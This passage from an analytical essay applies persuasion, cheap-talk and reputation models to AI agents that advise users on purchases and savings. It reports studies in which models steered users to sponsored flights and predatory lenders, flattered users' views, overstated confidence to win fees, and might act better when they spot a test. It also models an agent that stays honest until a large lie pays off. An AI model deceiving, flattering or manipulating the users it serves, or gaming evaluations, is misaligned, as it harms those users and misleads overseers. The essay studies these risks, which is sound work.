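The 60 per cent depends on the agent keeping to its rule. Suppose it has announced the rule and now sees a product that does not suit the user. Under the rule, it must withhold the recommendation four times out of seven, but recommending would bring a sale. An agent free to break the rule will recommend the product every time, which leads back to the babbling equilibrium, in which the user does not buy.

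A language model can arguably be treated as committed because its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are fixed when the provider deploys it. In Cheng and You's set-up, training produces a policy that gives the probability of each message in each state, which is mathematically the same as a disclosure rule. The provider sets this policy before any user arrives, and the model cannot change it during a conversation. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) also assumes that the AI agent commits.

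He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, reject the assumption as unrealistic for open-ended dialogue, because the user would have to know the rule before the conversation begins. The model also writes its message after reading the case, so Hasani Balyani and colleagues class its advice as cheap talk.

Fixed weights are weaker evidence of commitment than they seem, since an agent that recommends every product can have fixed weights too. The persuasion result requires someone to have chosen the rule as a whole, taking into account that each extra false recommendation makes the agent less credible. Training may not choose a rule this way. Cheng and You hold the receiver fixed while the sender learns, so exaggeration during training never makes the receiver more sceptical, and the sender learns whichever message works best on that receiver in each state. The user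 must also know the rule, but a provider can change the weights or the system prompt (standing instructions to the model, which users usually do not see) without telling her.

The user should act differently under the two views. If the agent is committed, she can learn from outsiders how often it recommends unsuitable products and apply Bayes' rule. On average, she does at least as well by following such an agent as by ignoring it. If the agent is not committed and wants every sale, she should disregard its recommendations, however well it has behaved in tests. The difference is smaller for the savings agent, because she can rely on the range it gives her even without commitment.

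#### Partial commitment

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, study a case between full commitment and none. Their sender follows a fixed policy with probability ρ and otherwise says whatever it likes, and the receiver cannot tell which. In the shop, an agent not bound by its policy recommends everything, so if ρ is 0.8, unsuitable products are recommended at least 20 per cent of the time. The agent can still sell 60 per cent of the time, but only if its fixed policy recommends 2/7 of the unsuitable products instead of 3/7. If ρ is below 4/7, even a perfectly honest policy cannot offset the recommendations made outside it, and the user stops buying.

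In Zhang and Li's model, a trusted certifier publishes a sample of the agent's recommendations, together with the true states, before the user relies on the agent. She follows the agent's recommendations if the sample implies that they are worth following. Otherwise the channel is shut and she decides on her own. She therefore does not need to work out the agent's fixed policy. In the shop, she only needs to know whether a recommended product is at least as likely as not to suit its buyer.

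The model assumes that the sender cannot influence the sample and that the same kind of sender then serves the user. An agent that behaves better when it recognises a test would break the first assumption, and a provider that updates its model after certification would break the second. Zhang and Li also take the fixed policy as given, so they do not explain why a provider would choose to install one.

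#### Substitutes for commitment

Evidence that the user can verify may replace commitment. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender gathers information privately and then decides what to disclose, but cannot fake what it discloses. It can still achieve the full-commitment payoff if it can always run at least one test and the receiver has a response that the sender never prefers to the outcomes of persuasion. In the shop, that response is refusing to buy. The agent could run a crude compatibility test that all suitable products and 3/7 of unsuitable ones pass, and show the user the result. She buys if she sees a pass and refuses if she sees a fail or no result. A verifiable test report therefore does not protect her if the agent chose the test.

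He and colleagues propose a replacement, but it is a much less convincing safeguard. Their persuader describes its own honesty during the conversation, for example by telling a car buyer how likely it would be to lie about a bad car. The buyer then uses that probability to interpret its claim. In 100 test scenarios, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5 each persuaded other language models 98 per cent of the time when they spelled out this calculation, compared with 58 and 63 per cent when they used simple conversational appeals.

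However, nothing forces the persuader to follow the odds it states. A shop agent could claim to recommend 3/7 of unsuitable products but actually recommend all of them. A user who believed this claim would buy every time and get a suitable product only 30 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that models tend to accept the rule a persuader says it follows, which is a weakness in an agent that shops on someone's behalf.

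### How much a user can gain from a persuading agent

Yachbes and Tardos extend the shopping example to many decisions at once. The state is a string of n bits, which might record whether each of n products suits the user. She guesses every bit, and her payoff is the number she gets right. The agent's payoff is the number of bits she guesses to be 1. The agent sees the whole string, but it has committed in advance to a rule for what to tell her, and she knows the rule. With n = 1, this is the shopping example.

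Let R₀ be the number of bits she gets right on average from her prior alone, and R the number she gets right when the agent uses its best rule. If several rules are equally good for the agent, R refers to the one that is best for her. Yachbes and Tardos prove that

R ≤ (n + R₀)/2

The agent's advice therefore removes at most half of the errors she would make alone. If she would get 70 per cent right without it, she gets at most 85 per cent right with it. She can get half the bits right on average from the prior, so R is at most 3/2 times R₀.

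The proof first bounds the combined payoff of the user and the agent. If she guesses that a bit is 1, the agent gets a point, and she gets one only if the bit is 1. If she guesses 0, only she can get a point. Their joint score on a bit is therefore at most 1 plus the value of the bit. Over the whole string, R + S ≤ n + P, where R is the user's payoff, S is the agent's payoff and P is the expected number of 1s. A higher guaranteed payoff for the agent therefore lowers this upper bound on the user's payoff.

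The proof then finds a lower bound on S from a simple rule that the agent can always use. The agent draws a second string at random from the prior and shows her both strings without telling her which is real. Each is equally likely to be the real one, so she guesses 1 wherever at least one of them has a 1. If a bit is 1 with probability p, she guesses 1 there with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The agent's best rule must do at least as well as this one. For example, when every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, S is at least 3n/4. Then R is at most n + n/2 − 3n/4 = 3n/4. Since R₀ = n/2, this gives the factor of 3/2.

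If the bits are independent, the user may gain nothing, because the agent can treat each bit as a separate shopping problem and apply the same kind of rule every time. With ten independent products that each suit her with probability 0.3, on average she buys six and makes seven correct decisions, the same number as without advice. She gains little if the bits are only weakly dependent. If every string is at least 1 − η times as likely as it would be under independence, she gains at most ηn correct guesses, which is half a guess when η = 0.05 and there are ten products.

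Strong links can force the agent to reveal more. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-bit example in which the string 010111 has probability 0.3, 001000 and 111000 have probability 0.2 each, and 100101, 100110 and 100011 have probability 0.1 each. Under the agent's best rule, each message is a recommended set of guesses that narrows the possibilities to two equally likely strings.

| Recommended guesses | Probability | Strings that remain possible | Bits she gets right on average |
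|---|---|---|---|
| 100111 | 0.2 | 100101, 100110 | 5 |
| 011111 | 0.4 | 001000, 010111 | 3.5 |
| 111011 | 0.2 | 100011, 111000 | 4 |
| 111111 | 0.2 | 010111, 111000 | 3.5 |

She gets 3.9 bits right on average, compared with 3.1 from her prior alone, a ratio of 39/31 or about 1.26. She gains because, as the first message shows, the agent wants her to think that each of the last two bits could well be 1, but the only strings that make this plausible also reveal the first four bits. On average the agent gets her to guess 1 for five of the six bits. It would get 5.8 if the bits were independent but each just as likely to be 1, so it loses exactly the 0.8 bits that she gains.

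The largest possible ratio lies between 39/31 and 3/2, but its exact value is not yet known. These bounds apply only to an agent that pursues its own payoff perfectly and faces no competing adviser. An honest agent would let the user get all n bits right. Since she knows the agent's rule, she can never do worse than R₀. A user who trusts an agent more than its rule justifies has no such guarantee, so the harm from a persuading agent depends largely on how well people discount what it tells them.

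### Models that have a sponsor

Providers say their current advertising mainly involves choosing which ads to show. OpenAI matches ads to the content of the conversation. Google uses both the user's query and the generated answer to serve ads in AI Overviews, its AI summaries in search results. Microsoft uses signals from conversations with its Copilot assistant, and Meta uses people's interactions with its AI features to personalise ads across its apps. According to *Monetizing Intelligence*, when ads launched in ChatGPT in February 2026, users could avoid them by paying for a Plus or Pro subscription or by accepting fewer free messages a day. In the United States, Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill that would ban chatbot advertising to minors.

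A provider can go further and ask the model itself to favour a sponsor. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* by having 23 models act as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour certain airlines but did not order them to, so a model could put the customer first without disobeying. Each model chose between a sponsored flight and an unsponsored one that cost about half as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1, 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus.

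Wu and colleagues used US advertising rules and a linguistic theory of cooperative conversation to identify seven such conflicts. In one, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative about nine times out of ten. Models rarely lied about the facts of a flight. More often, they described the sponsored option in glowing terms, left out an unfavourable price or did not mention the sponsorship. In another conflict, a customer's question was relevant to a sponsor whose service would probably harm her, such as a predatory lender. GPT-5.1 recommended the lender in 71 per cent of trials.

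#### The replication and the users' prompts

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated these tests on ten open-weight models and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time, and the two OpenAI models 53 per cent. The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on another language model's judgement of which flight each reply recommends. For the same replies from the open-weight models, the rate was 47 per cent with one judge model and 71 per cent with another.

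The replication also compared four short additions that a user could make to her request. The figures below are average rates of sponsored recommendations.

| What the user adds | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
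| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The table of flights may not account for the whole effect, since that request also includes an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. Without such an instruction, a model has to guess how much the user cares about price. The last two prompts state her goal, and much of their effect may come from that. They are also easiest to apply when options differ mainly in price and the model has the full list. In the savings example, there is no such list she could check the agent's number against.

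An operator's system prompt that put the customer first reduced GPT-4o's sponsored recommendations from 45 to 26 per cent, while the user's request for a table reduced them to zero. But a user in financial distress may not know to ask for a comparison. Both OpenAI models promoted a sponsored payday lender to such a user in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a keyword search, so they include some replies that mentioned a lender only to warn against it, but a manual check of 30 replies suggested that such cases were rare.

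The models did not respond to the size of the commission as a self-interested seller would. When the researchers raised the commission from 1 to 20 per cent, the share of sponsored recommendations from GPT-3.5 Turbo changed by only a few percentage points. When they raised the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000, the share rose by about 80 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, but Wu and colleagues also found that wealth mattered far more than commission. A sentence in a system prompt evidently does not give a model the kind of payoff to maximise that the theory assumes. The model seems to recommend the sponsored option when the customer can afford it.

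### How people respond to a persuading model

Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 121 randomised trials in which AI models were as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour. Most such research concerns opinions, but Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested purchases in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose one book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine, and the others talked to a chatbot running on Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b.

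Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column of the table gives the average share of each participant's named books that were sponsored, counting participants who noticed no bias as zero.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identified sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
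| Chat that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chat format alone made little difference to the share of participants who chose a sponsored book, but that share more than doubled when the model was told to persuade them. The five models did not differ significantly. When the model was also told to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people, but only 14.6 per cent of participants noticed any bias.

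The models persuaded mostly by choosing what to mention and what to emphasize, as in the theory, and rarely made outright false claims. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model attached caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation.

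Participants who saw the labels did not behave like the receiver in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. Sponsorship was random, so it gave them no information about whether a book would suit them. A reader who fully discounted the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time, but more than half of the participants did. The labels may still have had an effect. The difference of 5.7 percentage points between the labelled and unlabelled groups was not statistically significant, but the standard errors are compatible with a reduction of about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues also recruited the labelled group in February 2026 and the unlabelled group in January, so the comparison is between two separate studies.

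The harm to participants is less clear. When they could exchange the book for $1, between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept it, and the groups did not differ significantly. After the researchers told them which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by about 1 point in the search group. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these books were no worse on average than the others. A company that pays to promote an inferior or overpriced product would do more harm. The experiment also did not test whether people resist persuasion better when more is at stake than the price of an e-book.

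### Dearer recommendations for richer users

A model may recommend more expensive goods even when nobody sponsors them. In tests by Wu and colleagues, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1 per cent of privileged users and 48.6 per cent of disadvantaged ones. The models inferred each user's status from details such as occupation. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. All ten open-weight models in the replication showed a gap in the same direction.

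Priyanshu and colleagues ran an experiment with no sponsor, in which rich and poor users made identical requests. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest gap. The flights it recommended to rich users cost $198 more than those it recommended to poor users, and the health insurance cost $284 more a month. For GPT-5.5, the gaps were $92 for flights and $122 a month for insurance. These figures pool several kinds of request, including some in which the user stated no preference about price.

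Most of the gap came from higher prices for the rich. Compared with recommendations made without any personal information, access to the user's data raised the price of recommended insurance by $172 a month for rich users and lowered it by only $14 for poor ones. Poor users gained more on flights, where the average recommendation was $51 cheaper for them and $85 more expensive for the rich. When rich users asked for the cheapest flight and were recommended a more expensive one, the models' replies rarely included any mention of a tradeoff between price and other factors.

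The agents could also infer wealth from a user's emails. When they had the full inbox but no profile, the gap on flights averaged a third of what it was when they could read the profile directly. Reading fewer emails sometimes made the gap larger. For Claude Opus 4.8, it was $248 after two emails and $59 after the whole inbox. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that agents limited to two emails open the financial ones first, and that the other messages in a full inbox weaken the impression of wealth. No model showed a significant gap when it could see only subject lines.

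Withholding financial information from the profile worked much better than withholding anything else. In the more capable models, it reduced gaps on flights from $74–$198 to roughly $10–$20. But a user who lets an agent search her inbox cannot easily withhold this information. If she does withhold it and wants a more comfortable flight, the agent will be less likely to suggest one unless she asks.

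## Honest mistakes, flattery and track records

An agent that shares the user's goal can still give her a wrong number. If she has her own estimate, she can combine the two. In the savings example, suppose she thinks the best share x is 0.40 and the agent reports 0.60. The standard deviation is 0.2 for her errors and 0.1 for the agent's.

### Combining two estimates

If both estimates are right on average and their errors are independent, the best combination weights each one by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. With u for the user's estimate and a for the agent's,

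combined estimate = (u/σᵤ² + a/σₐ²) / (1/σᵤ² + 1/σₐ²)

Her precision is 1/0.04 = 25 and the agent's is 1/0.01 = 100, so her estimate gets a fifth of the weight and the result is 0.56. Her average loss is 1 divided by the total precision, or 0.008. She would lose 0.04 by relying on herself and 0.01 by adopting the agent's number. (These figures ignore the ends of the scale.)

The benefit disappears if both estimates rest on the same source. Suppose the user and the agent have read the same market report, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent read it correctly, but the user read it hastily and added an error of her own. Her estimate is just the agent's plus extra error, so it deserves no weight. If she still gives it a fifth, her loss rises from 0.01 to 0.0112, although she believes it is 0.008. If the two estimates agree, she can conclude only that she read the report correctly.

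Averaging also does little to reduce an error that is always in the same direction. If the agent overstates x by 0.1 every time, the combined estimate is 0.08 too high on average. She would do better to find the offset and subtract it, but this works only if the agent does not change its reports in response.

### Telling a mistake from a conflict of interest

A mistaken agent's error stays the same when the user corrects for it, but a strategic agent has a reason to exaggerate more. If an agent's reports have been 0.1 too high, the user can therefore tell it that she will subtract 0.1 from now on and see how the reports change. If they stay the same, the correction works. If they rise by 0.1, the agent has cancelled the correction. If they fall by 0.1, the agent may be well-meaning and have accepted that its numbers were too high, so the user should stop subtracting.

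An agent can react to a user's correction only if it knows about it, so the user would have to mention it in the conversation. A provider's next round of training could also respond to corrections that many users make without mentioning them. An agent whose reports don't change in response to corrections may still have a conflict of interest, as the language models tested by Hasani Balyani and colleagues did.

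A conflicted agent's false reports can also look like honest mistakes. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that tells the user how likely it is to succeed at a task. She can pay a fee to delegate the task, or do it herself, which costs her more but always succeeds. Some agents report honestly, while strategic ones want as many fees as possible. She has to delegate a task to learn whether the agent can do it.

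Suppose a completed task is worth 10 to the user, doing it herself costs 4 and the agent's fee is 1. She does better by delegating if the agent's probability of success is above 1 − (4 − 1)/10 = 0.7. Half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent completes easy tasks with probability 0.9 and hard ones with probability 0.3. In the last round, strategic agents no longer benefit from a good reputation, so they claim high confidence every time. If half of all agents are honest, two thirds of high-confidence reports concern easy tasks, and the chance of success after such a report is exactly 0.7. If fewer than half are honest, she should do the work herself whatever the agent reports.

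In earlier rounds a strategic agent has a reputation to protect, but Arghal and colleagues prove that it still won't always be honest in equilibrium. If the user expected every agent to report honestly, she would attribute every failure to bad luck, so an agent could claim high confidence on a hard task without looking dishonest. An agent can also protect its reputation by understating its confidence, because the user then does the task herself and never sees the agent fail. Understating occurs in equilibrium only if she believes that honest agents are a minority.

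Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent and told it its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. On real tasks, where it had to estimate its own accuracy, the incentive to win fees made its confidence reports less accurate and less informative. They calculate that the model's reporting eliminates 68 per cent of the gains from delegation. Information missing from the reports accounts for 71 per cent of this loss, and even a user who understands the agent cannot recover that information. The agent in this game collects its fee whether it succeeds or fails, so the result does not cover agents that earn more for accurate forecasts.

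### Flattery: hearing one's own opinion back

A user often states her own view when she asks for advice, and language models tend to agree with it, which researchers call sycophancy. In the savings example, suppose the agent's evidence points to 0.60, but she says she favours 0.40 and the agent reports 0.50. If she treats this as an independent estimate and gives it four fifths of the weight, she invests 0.48 instead of 0.56. Her own opinion then gets 60 per cent of the weight in the result instead of 20 per cent. Her average loss is 0.016, twice what it would be if the agent reported its own estimate.

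An agent can also flatter by choosing evidence to fit the user's opinion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a user who reasons by Bayes' rule. She states a hypothesis, picking each one with the probability she currently assigns to it. The agent then shows her an example of what she would see if that hypothesis were true, and she mistakes the example for evidence about the real world.

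Suppose a user thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a fund suits her. Suitable funds get favourable reviews 80 per cent of the time and unsuitable ones 40 per cent of the time. In 70 per cent of conversations she tells the agent that the fund suits her, and in the rest she says that it does not. The agent then finds a review that is as likely to be favourable as a review of the kind of fund she described. The review is favourable 68 per cent of the time, which raises her probability to 82 per cent. An unfavourable review lowers it to 44 per cent. Her probability therefore averages 70 per cent, where she began, whether or not the fund suits her. If the agent instead chose a review of the actual fund at random, her probability would average 75 per cent if the fund was suitable and 59 per cent if it was not.

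Her confidence still grows. If the exchange goes on long enough, she has a 70 per cent chance of becoming almost certain that the fund suits her and a 30 per cent chance of becoming almost certain that it does not, whatever the truth. This happens without any wishful thinking, because she wrongly assumes that the agent picked its evidence impartially. She makes no other mistake.

#### An experiment with a hidden rule

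Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people, who had to discover a rule behind sets of three numbers. The first set was 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An agent running on GPT-5.1 supplied the new sets. Many people guess that the numbers must increase by 2. Among the sets that obey the true rule, an agent might offer 8-10-12 to confirm this guess or 2-8-14 to contradict it.

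| How the agent chose new sets | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing sets | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth group talked to an agent told to make them feel intelligent and correct, and 11.8 per cent found the rule. The clearest result is the gap between the random sets and the model's default behaviour. Discovery rates did not differ significantly between the confirming and contradicting agents. About 16 per cent of the random group left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of the confirming group, which may distort the last column. The task was abstract, with little at stake. It also suits the theory unusually well, because the typical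 guess is a special case of the true rule, so examples that fit the guess can never refute it.

### False beliefs that feed themselves

In early 2025, after weeks of talking to a chatbot, an accountant named Eugene Torres came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people highly confident of outlandish beliefs. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, ask whether flattery could lead even someone who reasons perfectly to hold such beliefs with high confidence.

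Their simulated user starts undecided between a true and a false claim. In each round she voices one of them, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The agent privately sees two facts, each of which supports the truth with probability 0.6 and otherwise supports the falsehood. With probability π it flatters her by reporting whichever fact, real or invented, best supports what she just said. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it correctly. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often she became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood.

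A user who believes the agent is impartial shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 towards whichever side each report supports. She reaches 99 per cent confidence in one side once its reports outnumber the other's by 12. With an impartial agent, the chance that the false side ever gets 12 reports ahead is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8 per cent. In the simulations, the rate of delusion was significantly higher than with an impartial agent even at π = 0.1, and it reached 50 per cent at π = 1. An agent that invented reports at random, without regard to her opinion, did less damage.

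#### Two remedies

Chandra and colleagues first barred the agent from inventing anything. Delusion became less common, but its rate still rose with π because the agent could choose which of its two facts to mention. When the user voices the falsehood, at least one of the facts supports it 64 per cent of the time, so a flattering agent can mention a supporting fact that often, while an impartial agent would do so 40 per cent of the time. If the agent always flatters, a user who is more than about 71 per cent sure of the falsehood is more likely to hear support for it than evidence against it.

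The second remedy was to warn the user how a flattering agent chooses its reports. She still had to infer from the conversation how often the agent flattered. The warning made delusion much rarer, though it was still significantly more common than with an impartial agent when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. If the agent was more sycophantic than that, she could detect the flattery. With both remedies combined, delusion was significantly more common than with an impartial agent when π was 0.2 or higher. An agent limited to true facts misled the warned user more often than one that could invent facts, probably because selected true facts are harder to recognise as flattery.

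If a warned user follows Bayes' rule and her initial beliefs about the claim and about π are accurate, the chance that she ever becomes 99 per cent sure of the falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the possible values of π. Even a risk this small matters with a billion users. Real people may also be less cautious than this ideal reasoner. Torres kept talking to his chatbot after he came to suspect that it was flattering him. In experiments that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed flattery grew sceptical, while others thought it acceptable or even desirable.

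The simulations show that flattery could produce such spirals, but not how many of the recorded cases it caused. The right value of π is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues put it at 50 to 70 per cent for frontier models, based on a 2025 benchmark called SycEval. Batista and Griffiths report that models behaved sycophantically in 58.2 per cent of cases on that benchmark, but switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7 per cent.

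A user can reduce sycophancy by not revealing what she thinks. *SWAY* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models were substantially more sycophantic when the user made a statement than when she asked a question, and more so when she wrote in the first person. "What are the main risks and benefits of this fund?" is therefore a safer prompt than "I think this fund is right for me."

### Is flattery a bid for approval?

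People often rate agreeable answers more highly, so training on their ratings can teach a model to seek approval by agreeing, even when the user wants the truth. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that much of this flattery is closer to a mistake than to a conflict of interest. On their account, a model revises its answer when it reads new information, which is usually sensible, but gives the user's unsupported claim too much weight.

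The researchers gave two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. Each prompt included a claim in favour of a wrong answer, and the source of the claim varied. The models followed the user's claim more often than a neutral third party's, but followed apparently credible sources, such as an expert or a reference work, far more often than either. They were also more likely to follow a source when the prompt described it as more accurate in the past. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually switched to the source's.

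Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. A model that agreed only to please the user should have stopped when the user could not see the answer, but the user's false claim influenced the models about equally in both cases. This is evidence against the models deliberately seeking approval, though they may still have learned to agree because agreement won approval in training. The prompts in both cases also said that only factual correctness counted, which may have weakened any motive to flatter.

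If sycophancy is excessive updating, reducing it may make an agent stubborn. In a comparison that also included questions the models had first got wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78 per cent. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 was therefore harder both to mislead and to correct. System prompts that warned models against deferring to the user also made them less responsive to credible sources.

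The researchers found a similar link in two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They identified 1,000 weights in each that supported sycophantic answers and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on general tasks, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. The researchers found no consistent evidence that excessive praise or emotional validation relies on the same mechanism. A user who tests an agent for flattery by telling it something false should therefore also give it a well-supported correction and see whether it changes its answer.

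### How long a track record has to be

A user who wants to correct an agent's offset must first measure it. Suppose the agent's reports equal x plus a fixed offset and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. She checks n reports against the true values and averages the errors. The 95 per cent margin around this average is 1.96 × 0.2/√n. To bring it down to 0.05, she needs

n = (1.96 × 0.2/0.05)² ≈ 61.5

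or 62 checked reports. A margin of 0.025 takes 246. If the noise is only 0.1, 16 reports are enough for a margin of 0.05. To find out whether the agent has reacted to an announced correction, she has to compare two averages, which for the same margin takes about 123 checked reports before the announcement and 123 after it.

A programmer may collect that many results in a week by running the agent's code, but a saver may wait years to learn what she should have invested, and the provider may replace the model in the meantime. Users could pool their records, but this helps only if the agent treats them alike, and Priyanshu and colleagues found that many models steer rich and poor users differently. The calculation also assumes that the offset is the same for every decision, but a strategic agent has good reason to vary it.

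### Honest until it matters

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser can demonstrate reliability only through its actions, so it benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information. It can also benefit from exploiting that reputation. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, write that an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend to have better opportunities later.

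Suppose a user follows an agent's advice until it first misleads her, then ignores it. She faces four decisions worth $1 each and then one worth $10. A hostile agent gains whatever she loses and loses whatever she gains. If it lies about the first decision, it gains $1 and loses its influence. If it gives honest advice four times, it loses $4 but then gains $10 by lying about the last decision, for a net gain of $6. It therefore builds a perfect record first. If the last decision were worth only $4, waiting would leave it with a net gain of zero, so it would lie at the start.

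If the user knows that a hostile agent would behave this way, she learns nothing from the four honest answers, because a friendly agent would have given them too. If she initially thought the agent was 50 per cent likely to be friendly, she still thinks so when she faces the $10 decision. She can learn from the record only if hostile agents sometimes lie about small matters. If they do so 30 per cent of the time, four honest answers raise her probability that the agent is friendly to 1/(1 + 0.7⁴), or about 81 per cent.

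The user still benefits from a hostile agent's advice while it builds its reputation. In Sobel's theory, this is a reason for long relationships without binding contracts. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes a later version by Bénabou and Laroque in which even a good agent's information is sometimes wrong. In that version, one false report doesn't prove hostility, so a hostile agent can lie and keep some of its credibility.

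The user may also find it hard to carry out a threat never to listen again. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies an adviser who is the user's only source of information and advises her repeatedly, with no end date. After a lie, both sides may gain from agreeing to start afresh, so an adviser who foresees this has less reason to fear being caught. If the two can renegotiate, the user cannot get close to the best outcome that repeated advice could otherwise give her.

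### Good advisers who avoid looking biased

Reputation can also distort the advice of a well-meaning adviser. In Morris's model, an investor decides how much to put into a risky asset, which is equally likely to do well or badly. The adviser has a signal about how the asset will do, which is right with probability γ. A good adviser wants what the investor wants, and a bad one always wants a larger investment. Afterwards the investor sees how the asset did, updates her opinion of the adviser, and makes a second decision of the same kind.

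Suppose γ is 0.75 and the investor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the adviser is good. She expects a good adviser to report the signal truthfully and a bad one to always say "buy". After the first decision, her probability that the adviser is good changes as follows.

| Advice | Asset does well | Asset does badly |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy" | 43% | 20% |
| "Don't buy" | 100% | 100% |

Saying "buy" damages the adviser's reputation even when it proves right, because bad advisers say it more often. A good adviser with a favourable signal therefore has to choose between helping the investor now and being believed later. With squared losses, as in the savings example, saying "don't buy" despite the signal raises the expected loss on the first decision by 0.222 and lowers it on the second by 0.0186. A good adviser will lie if the second decision matters more than about 12 times as much as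 the first.

Once the investor expects such lies, "don't buy" carries less information, so a lie does less immediate harm and becomes more tempting. Morris proves that if the second decision is important enough, the first round of advice conveys nothing. Reputation may therefore restrain a bad adviser and help the investor identify one, but it may also keep a good adviser from conveying useful information.

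An AI agent might behave the same way if training rewarded it for keeping users' trust, for example by not recommending its provider's own fund even when that fund is the best one. The result depends on the investor knowing which way a bad adviser is biased, and on the adviser being unable to prove what it knows. If the adviser can show her its evidence, concern for its reputation can support honest advice. The problem is also less likely if a good adviser values telling the truth for its own sake.

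### From small matters to large ones

If an agent's errors are honest, the user can rely on its record for larger decisions of the same kind. An agent that has estimated the right share of $1,000 to invest to within 0.05 should do equally well with $100,000, provided the funds and the user's circumstances are similar. A record on simple index funds is weak evidence of how well the agent can judge a private company.

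If the agent may have a conflict of interest, the record has to include cases in which the agent would have gained by cheating. This is more likely when the stakes rise gradually, so that no single decision matters much more than all the later ones combined. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, find this pattern in a model where the adviser doubts the motives of the person receiving the advice. When the possible conflict is large, the stakes start small and grow. The larger the conflict, the smaller they start and the faster they grow. At each step, a recipient with a hidden bias is indifferent between acting on it and waiting, and sometimes acts on it and so reveals it.

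A user of a commercial agent can compare what the provider gains from one bad recommendation with what it stands to lose. Suppose the provider earns $5 a month from a subscriber who would otherwise stay for another 24 months. If she is certain to discover a bad recommendation and leave, the provider loses $120, so a commission below $120 is not worth taking. If she would discover it only one time in ten, the expected loss is $12, which deters only commissions below that amount. If she was about to cancel anyway, the risk of losing her does not deter the provider at all.

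A record on small matters is also more informative if the agent cannot tell which matters are small. An agent that sees only a request to compare two funds does not know whether $100 or $100,000 depends on the answer, so it cannot choose to lie only when the sum is large. But the user often reveals the amount, and an agent with access to her email or bank account can look it up.

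## How far to follow an agent whose goals are unknown

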